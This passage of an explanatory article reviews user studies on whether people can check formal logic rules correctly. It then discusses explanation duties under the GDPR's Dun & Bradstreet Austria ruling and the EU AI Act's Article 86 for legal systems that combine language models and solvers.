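The study's 62 participants judged rules for a simple game on a grid. The blue player has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. A formula limits the plans that blue can follow, for example by requiring blue to reach the flag within the first ten steps and to stay away from red throughout. Participants had to decide whether every plan that fits the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could fit it.

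Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the formulas were valid, meaning every plan that fits them wins, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The team showed the formulas in three formats: the original symbols, English text with one condition per line, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The hard part was probably working out what all the conditions together allow.

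Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. The correlation between participants' self-rated familiarity and their scores was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The earlier studies that Siu and colleagues review tested only people with some training. In one, computer scientists who knew Z, a software specification language, often relied on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to real things. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience mattered more. In another study, students taking a class on formal specification correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in Z, 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations.

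Legal formulas often use familiar terms. A lawyer who reads Dishonest(x, y) may assume that the predicate has the legal meaning of dishonesty, but the system might apply it to anyone who takes something without asking.

The most worrying result for legal review is that participants approved formulas more often than not, even when the formula allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

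A lawyer checking the theft rule that leaves out the intention to deprive could make the same mistake by testing it on Mara's sale of the bicycle but not on the two-hour loan. Lawyers may be less prone to this than the participants, because their work includes looking for cases where a rule fails. Siu and colleagues suggest that training for people who check formulas could borrow from auditing and from legal professions that deal with rule-breaking.

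### Asking people for examples

A follow-up experiment made people look for such cases. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave 55 participants ten formulas each in a similar game, with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. They divided the participants into three groups:

- One group simply answered.
- One group had to support each answer with examples. For "valid", they had to draw three plans that fit the formula and win. For "invalid", they had to draw one that fits the formula and loses.
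- One group did the same, and a program told them whether their plans really fit the formula.

Average accuracy was 65%, and Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. Guessing would give 50% with two possible answers and about 33% with three, so 65% with two answers is not clearly better than 45% with three.

One reason may be that a single losing plan proves a formula invalid, but three winning plans don't prove it valid. Someone who already believed a formula was valid could draw three winning plans without looking for a losing one.

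A solver could do that search instead, by comparing the rule with a second version or by computing minimal correction subsets. The lawyer would then judge only the cases or assumptions that the solver found. Neither experiment tested whether people check rules better with this help.

### Easier tasks, better results

Two other studies seem much more encouraging, but their participants had easier tasks. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets people ask about the behavior of a program driving a simulated car. The user picks conditions from drop-down menus, such as that the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. The system translates these choices into temporal logic and shows matching video clips.

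The team tested this on 38 people recruited online, after about ten minutes of training. Participants matched menu choices to video clips or descriptions in ordinary English, with four options per question. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and the group beat the 25% guessing rate on all six. Participants never had to read a formula or work out everything it allowed.

Two problems caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some participants confused relations such as "behind" and "in front of", and some ignored the condition on what happens between the start and end of the clip. A similar mistake could be serious in law, because a reader who understands the general rule may still skip a condition or exception that decides the case.

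Amitai and colleagues also asked 13 graduate students to find what triggered a hidden fault in the driving program, a task closer to checking a rule. Four of the eight students who could ask questions through the menus identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips. These groups are too small to establish much, but most of the students with menus used them to test their first guess and then revised it. A lawyer might likewise understand a rule better by testing it on cases than by reading it.

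In the other study, *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022) built a system that explains each prediction with an if-then rule. For example, a rule might say that a review is positive if it contains "amazing", "relaxing", "comfortable" and "enjoyable". Nine native English speakers considered 94.4% of the explanations good when the system classified reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and 90.7% when it predicted people's income.

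The participants judged whether an explanation was reasonable, not whether a rule was correct in every case. An explanation could count as good even if it included an irrelevant word, such as "are" in "amazing, are". The study also didn't test whether people can read logic, because the team presented every explanation as a plain list of features to compare several methods fairly.

One of their examples shows how a reasonable explanation can differ from an accurate one. The system often cited the seemingly irrelevant word "vegas" as a reason for calling a review positive. When the team stopped it from using the word, it got a review wrong that had no other obvious sign of the writer's opinion, so the model may really have relied on "vegas". In a legal system, a reviewer who removed every odd-looking condition might produce a better rule, but could also no longer see what drives the model's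 decisions.

| Study | What people had to do | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, 62 people | Decide whether every plan a formula allows will win | 45% right | 33% |
| Hurley and colleagues, 55 people | The same, with two answers instead of three | 65% right | 50% |
| Amitai and colleagues, 38 people | Match menu choices to a clip or description | About 90% right on four of six questions | 25% |
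| Lee and colleagues, 9 people | Say whether an explanation is reasonable | 94.4% and 90.7% rated good | No right answer |

None of these studies tested legal rules, and none was designed to test lawyers or judges. A theft rule with four conditions may be easier to check than many of the game formulas because it is shorter and involves no timing. But the game has exact rules and one correct answer to every question, whereas legally trained people wrote noticeably different rules for the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act. Two competent reviewers might therefore disagree about whether a legal rule is right.

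### Does formal notation make people too trusting?

People might trust a formula more than they should because it looks precise. The evidence is indirect. In the first game experiment, participants were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Hurley and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of research on explainable AI, which found that people often performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

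Neither result shows that the notation itself was responsible. Participants in the first experiment preferred the English version to the symbols, which doesn't suggest that symbols impress people. To isolate the effect of notation, researchers would have to show the same faulty rule to some people in symbols and to others in prose, then compare what share of each group accepts it.

A message such as "verified by the solver" might be more misleading than any symbol, because a judge might think it means the rules state the law correctly. A more careful message would name the check the solver ran and list the facts a language model supplied.

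### A refused phone contract

Legal duties to explain a decision depend on what the affected person can understand and use. The leading case in the European Union began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

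When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The explanation is meant to let the person respond to the decision and contest it.

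The court ruled that a company can't satisfy the duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile like this one, the court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

This would exclude some of the most obvious uses of formal rules. An insurer that refused a claim automatically could not simply send the customer several pages of Prolog, or the full derivation of the verdict. It could, however, use the rules to prepare a shorter explanation. A solver can identify the condition that failed, and the insurer can change one fact and run the program again to see whether the claim would then succeed. The customer would receive something like this:

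*We refused your claim because your policy requires a hormone test within the past year and we have no record of one. If you had sent us a recent test result, we would have approved the claim.*

The words "actually applied" matter just as much for systems in which a language model applies its own rules. The customer in the Austrian case had received an explanation, but the national court saw clear signs that it was false. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and had sent her a score indicating very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice held that, if the national court confirmed the difference, the company had to explain how it obtained the real result. By the same reasoning, a clear and legally correct rule would not be an adequate explanation if the model had decided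 on some other basis.

With a solver, an organization can at least show that the verdict follows from the rules and facts. It must also tell the person which of their personal data it used, so it needs a record of the facts the language model extracted. The customer could then point out that the model had overlooked her test result.

A company might also refuse to disclose its rules because they are trade secrets. The court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A provision of Austrian law generally excluded access when a trade secret was involved, but a country can't exclude access in advance for all such cases.

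The judgment probably has little direct effect on a judge who uses a model's output but makes the decision herself, because the decision is then not solely automated. But it suggests a useful standard for such a judge. Without having to read logical notation such as ∀x ∀y, Mara should be able to learn from the explanation that the verdict depended on her intention to keep the bicycle, and that proof of a two-hour loan would have changed it.

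### Courts under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that help judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The Act's right to an explanation, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a system in all but one of the Annex III categories. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

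The organization must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the law can make exceptions.

How much a judge must rely on the system for Article 86 to apply is open to argument. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* shows that a recital, an introductory passage explaining the Act's purpose, refers to decisions based "mainly" on that output. If a judge reads a model's theft rule, checks the evidence independently and reaches the same verdict, a court could reasonably argue that the decision was not based mainly on the model.

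A set of formal rules would meet only part of this duty. The theft rule lists the main legal elements of a conviction, but the explanation would also need a reason for each finding, such as Dishonest(mara, bicycle), and a reference to the evidence.

The rules also leave out the AI system's role. If a court used a system like L4L, the explanation would have to describe what the language models and the solver each did, and how the human judge used the result. It matters to Mara whether the judge decided what she intended after hearing the evidence or accepted a line that a model had already filled in.

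### Which duties apply now

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but many of its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, which gives courts and their suppliers about another year.

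The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended list of dates, which postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A court could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply. A defendant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to delay it.

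Most of the standards that would help organizations comply are also unfinished. The European Parliament reports that one, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and that the others were still in development. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until more standards exist, a supplier that offers formal rules as part of its compliance will have to show that it meets the requirements without the help of that presumption.
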